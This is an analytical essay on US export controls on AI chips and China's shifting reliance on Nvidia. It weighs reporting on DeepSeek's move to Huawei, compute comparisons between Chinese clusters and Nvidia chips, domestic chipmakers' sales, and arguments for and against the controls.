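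Stockpiling weakens an export control most when buyers know about the control in advance. IFP gives the example of high-bandwidth memory, which makes the H20 fast at inference. News of the planned restrictions leaked nearly six months before BIS imposed them in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile more than a year's supply.

The most recent large orders are for another weaker chip, the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with the US limits. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is about twice the value of the H20 orders of early 2025.

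## What does she report about the effects on Chinese AI, and does other evidence agree?

The May 2026 feature describes Nvidia's troubles in China, but Cao and Ji also write, in their own voice, that recent events show the rapid rise of China's AI industry and its "decreasing reliance on Nvidia's technology", although chips remain central to the rivalry. Some of those events were decisions by Beijing to keep out the H20 and then the H200. A company that cannot import a chip may still need it, so these decisions are better evidence of government policy than of what Chinese developers can do without. The feature's main example, however, is a choice that a developer announced itself.

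### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was turning to Huawei's chips. Six days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had warned of this and called it "a horrible outcome" for the United States. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but his warning also had some basis beyond that. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to run, so software it adapts to Huawei's chips makes those chips more useful to other companies too.

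How far the move reduces DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia depends on which work it transfers. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, an SCMP explainer, distinguishes two stages of training that come before a finished model is ready for inference:

- Pre-training, in which the model learns basic patterns from a huge body of data, takes the most computing power.
- Post-training adjusts the model to follow instructions.

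According to Shen, Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference by June 2026, but no developer was known to have pre-trained a top Chinese model on them.

Inference is easier than training because data passes through the model in one direction. In training, the system also compares the output with a target, sends corrections back through every layer and updates the parameters. Slow links between chips delay these updates.

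Huawei has made some progress with post-training. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) reported that a team including Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team updated all the parameters, which is much more demanding than the common shortcut of adjusting a small share of them. The account came from the Shenzhen government, which named Huawei and several local research institutes as partners, but not DeepSeek. The project is good evidence that Huawei's chips can refine a very large model, but it provides little evidence about which chips DeepSeek uses for its own training.

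Cao's report of 27 February on Moore Threads, a Beijing chip designer, concerns inference. The company said its MTT S5000 chip was now compatible with three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it is a fairly light load. Compatibility matters because developers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips and won't switch if their models fail to run. It doesn't show how fast the S5000 runs the models or whether it could have trained them. In *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*, Cao (2026) reported the company's July claim that the chip's computing efficiency matched top international alternatives.

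Chinese AI developers initially made very little use of local chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared only in January 2024. Shen's list of five recent models that used local chips therefore shows a real change, even though it includes no top model pre-trained on them.

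### How much computing power is in a 10,000-card cluster?

On 5 May Cao described an "arms race" among Chinese cities and technology companies to build 10,000-card clusters, which shorten training times. A month earlier, she and Iris Deng reported that Alibaba had launched one with China Telecom in Shaoguan, Guangdong province. It uses Zhenwu chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip design arm. According to Quartz (2026), the two companies expect to expand it to 100,000 chips, and Alibaba's cloud unit describes it as "fully domestic".

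Alibaba says that the cluster can train models with hundreds of billions of parameters and that signals cross it in four microseconds, according to NDTV's *China steps up AI race as Alibaba unveils 10,000-card computing cluster*. A short delay helps the chips work together, but neither the delay nor the number of cards measures how much each chip can calculate.

Huawei's chips allow a rough conversion. The Ascend 910C has a total processing performance of 12,800, against 15,832 for Nvidia's H100 and H200. To match 10,000 of the Nvidia chips on paper, a company needs:

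10,000 × 15,832 ÷ 12,800 ≈ 12,400 Ascend 910Cs.

The gap is wider in use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) attributes the figure of 60 per cent of the H100's performance to DeepSeek's researchers. On that basis, the company needs about 16,700 chips (10,000 ÷ 0.6) to match 10,000 H100s.

Huawei's next generation of chips, the Ascend 950, does not reduce the number. In July, Huawei showed a system of 1,024 of these chips at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, with a claimed speed of one exaFLOPS (a billion billion operations per second) in 8-bit calculations (Zhou and She, 2026, *From chips to systems*). Ten thousand H100s reach 19.8 exaFLOPS at the same precision, so matching them takes almost 20 of Huawei's systems.

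| Chip and basis of comparison | Chips needed to match 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, by total processing performance | about 12,400 |
| Ascend 910C, by DeepSeek's assessment | about 16,700 |
| Ascend 950, by Huawei's claimed 8-bit speed | about 20,000 |

The Council on Foreign Relations takes the newer 950's lower score as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling. That reading may be too harsh on the chip's design. The 910C lacks built-in support for the 8-bit format in which Huawei quotes the new system's speed, so developers who use that format may gain more from the 950 than its score suggests.

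The H100 is also an old chip to compare against. The council estimated in December 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, so matching 10,000 of the American chips would take about 50,000 Ascend 910Cs. It put the largest data centre then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. By DeepSeek's assessment, a cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs has the processing power of about 6,000 H200s, so it would take about 46 such clusters to equal Colossus.

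All these numbers assume that each chip does as much work in a large cluster as in a small one. In practice, chips in a larger cluster spend more of their time communicating with each other. If the 16,700 Huawei chips lost a further tenth of their working time this way, the company would need about 18,500.

In July, Cao and Chen's *What is a supernode, and why does it matter* described supernodes as systems that join hundreds or thousands of chips so tightly that they act as one computer. Chen Daliang, who runs the Shanghai computing company Suanova, told them that putting enough GPUs together was "definitely not" sufficient to make one. The consultancy Sinolytics calls supernodes "a workaround, not a cure" and notes that many suppliers are still at the prototype stage. The clusters are substantial engineering projects and give Chinese developers more computing power, but the figure of 10,000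 overstates how close they are to the largest American systems.

### What the sales figures measure

The 207.2 per cent rise that Cao and Ben Jiang reported for Biren brought its 2025 revenue to only 1.03 billion yuan, about $149 million, and the company still lost money. The growth rate is high partly because Biren's 2024 revenue was small, about 335 million yuan based on these figures. Biren's 2025 sales were less than 1 per cent of the $17 billion that Nvidia had earned in China in a single financial year.

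Growth has continued in 2026. Cao reported in July that Moore Threads expected first-half revenue to rise by between 135 and 149 per cent. Chi (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, reported that revenue rose by 147.42 per cent and the company's net loss shrank by almost 96 per cent. Cambricon, a larger designer of AI chips, doubled its revenue to 6 billion yuan and has made a profit for seven quarters in a row. Li (2026), in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*, says its further growth depends mainly on supply capacity.

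Profits elsewhere are less secure. Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026) reported that two GPU makers had moved from a loss to a profit. But Caixin's *AI芯片“四小龙”上半年营收大幅增长 资金压力仍大* (2026) found that none of the four young AI chip companies it covered was yet profitable on its main business. Both reports can be true because net profit can include other income, such as investment gains.

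These results are good evidence of demand but weak evidence of quality, since a customer who cannot get an Nvidia chip will buy an inferior one rather than go without. They also partly reflect a worldwide boom. Cao (2026) noted in July, in *Profits in China's chipmaking sector soar 2,500% in first half*, that a year earlier AI had not yet set off the global rush to build data centres. Comparing profits with that earlier period makes the growth look more impressive, and the boom would have raised Chinese chipmakers' profits even without export controls.

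Market shares come closer to measuring reliance on Nvidia. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Chinese chip suppliers would have 56 per cent, and chips designed by Chinese internet companies for their own use would make up the other 23 per cent.

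Foreign suppliers' share can fall because Chinese companies sell more, because foreign ones sell less, or both. Even if Chinese sales had stayed flat, a drop of roughly half in foreign sales would have cut the foreign share from 34 to 21 per cent. Chinese sales have grown quickly, so Chinese suppliers are replacing foreign ones, but the forecast alone can't show whether China has as much computing power as it would have had with free access to Nvidia.

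Estimates of the starting point also differ widely. An analyst at Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia alone had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, well above TrendForce's figure for all foreign suppliers. The two firms probably count different things.

### Alibaba's position as owner, buyer and rival

Alibaba, which owns the SCMP, would benefit from looser export controls because it buys Nvidia chips, but tight controls bring more customers to the chips it designs itself. Those chips are already used for more than Alibaba's own models. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026) reports that the newer Zhenwu M890 system also runs Kimi K3, a model from the start-up Moonshot AI.

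In her 24 February article on AI apps, Cao follows Alibaba's figures for orders placed through Qwen with the sentence "Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post." Her article on the H200 also disclosed the ownership.

The disclosure is most useful when a story favours Alibaba and readers cannot check it. For example, Cao reported, citing unnamed sources, that Alibaba had delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips and had overtaken Cambricon. Readers should know who owns the newspaper when they weigh such a report, but the ownership is not evidence that the report is wrong. Cao also covers news that is awkward for the company, reporting on 15 February that China's market regulator had summoned Alibaba and other companies to demand an end to excessive competition.

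### Shortages and continued use of Nvidia chips

In May, Cao reported that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thought the company would probably exceed its original target for capital spending. On 19 November, the day the US rule on remote access took effect, Wu said Alibaba might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had warned the day before that reduced access to computing power could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to Kok and colleagues.

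Both companies buy Chinese chips and have plenty of money, so their warnings suggest that domestic suppliers cannot quickly fill the gap. SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. DeepSeek's switch to Huawei has therefore left it facing another shortage. The limits on chipmaking tools restrict how fast Chinese factories can expand advanced production.

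Start-ups are in a worse position than the large companies. An analyst at Maybank expected Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they had invested early in their own data centres. Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from their rivals.

Some of the AI industry's reliance on Nvidia does not appear in Chinese sales figures. A forecast for servers sold in China presumably leaves out the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected this overseas supply to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Chinese companies were planning to use many more foreign chips while also buying more domestic ones.

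China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that Chinese developers "are still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models", through foreign data centres or illicit imports. The scale of the illicit trade is hard to establish. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, but Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the idea far-fetched.

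This evidence supports a narrower version of Cao and Ji's claim. Chinese companies rely less on Nvidia to run models and have begun to rely less on it for post-training, but they still appear to depend on it heavily to pre-train their most advanced models.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

In *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*, published on 1 June, Cao (2026) described companies under pressure from the controls building a range of domestic chips instead of seeking a single copy of Nvidia's. Some make general-purpose GPUs, while others make application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which trade flexibility for efficiency at a narrower set of calculations. Tom's Hardware went further in September, when its headline for *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* credited the controls with helping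 Chinese chipmakers as Nvidia and AMD leave the market.

Critics of the controls see this as a strategic mistake. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that the United States should sell China highly capable chips, though not its best, to weaken China's economic incentive to develop its own. Critics fear that Huawei's chips will become good and common enough for other countries to build their AI systems around them. A company entering those markets later would then have to persuade developers to rewrite their software as well as buy new chips.

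Brookings' *Ball game's over* treats the Chinese market as already lost and argues that extending the controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies. The November warnings from Tencent and Alibaba count against the second claim, at least in the short term, because the rule on overseas data centres was such an extension and it disrupted both companies' plans within days.

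Defenders of the controls reply that China would try to replace foreign chips with domestic ones anyway. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. It also quotes the view that Chinese governments will keep supporting high-tech industries even if the economy is weak. Beijing's resistance to the H20 and H200 fits this argument, since it suggests that selling China more American chips would not have ended its substitution policy. But the controls gave private companies a reason to buy domestic chips, which government encouragement alone might not have done.

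The Council on Foreign Relations makes the strongest numerical case that the controls work. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest target reported by people familiar with its plans, and four million in 2027. Even then, it projected that Huawei's output would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power to 2 per cent. The council also calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than the country could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029.

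The estimate compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide production, although China needs only enough chips for its own developers. It also leaves out Alibaba, which has reportedly delivered more than 560,000 Zhenwu M890 chips, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute*. That is more than half of Huawei's chip total for 2026 in the council's middle scenario, though the two companies' chips may differ in power.

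Huawei has since changed its schedule as well. The council expected the gap between the best American chips and Huawei's best to reach seventeen-fold by late 2027, assuming the Ascend 960 would arrive only in the last quarter of that year. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, another Global Times article, that Huawei now expects one version to be ready in the first quarter. If the 960 only just surpasses the H200, as the council's account of Huawei's plans implies, the gap would be roughly fourteen-fold. Huawei would still have to make the chip in large numbers, in factories that are already almost full.
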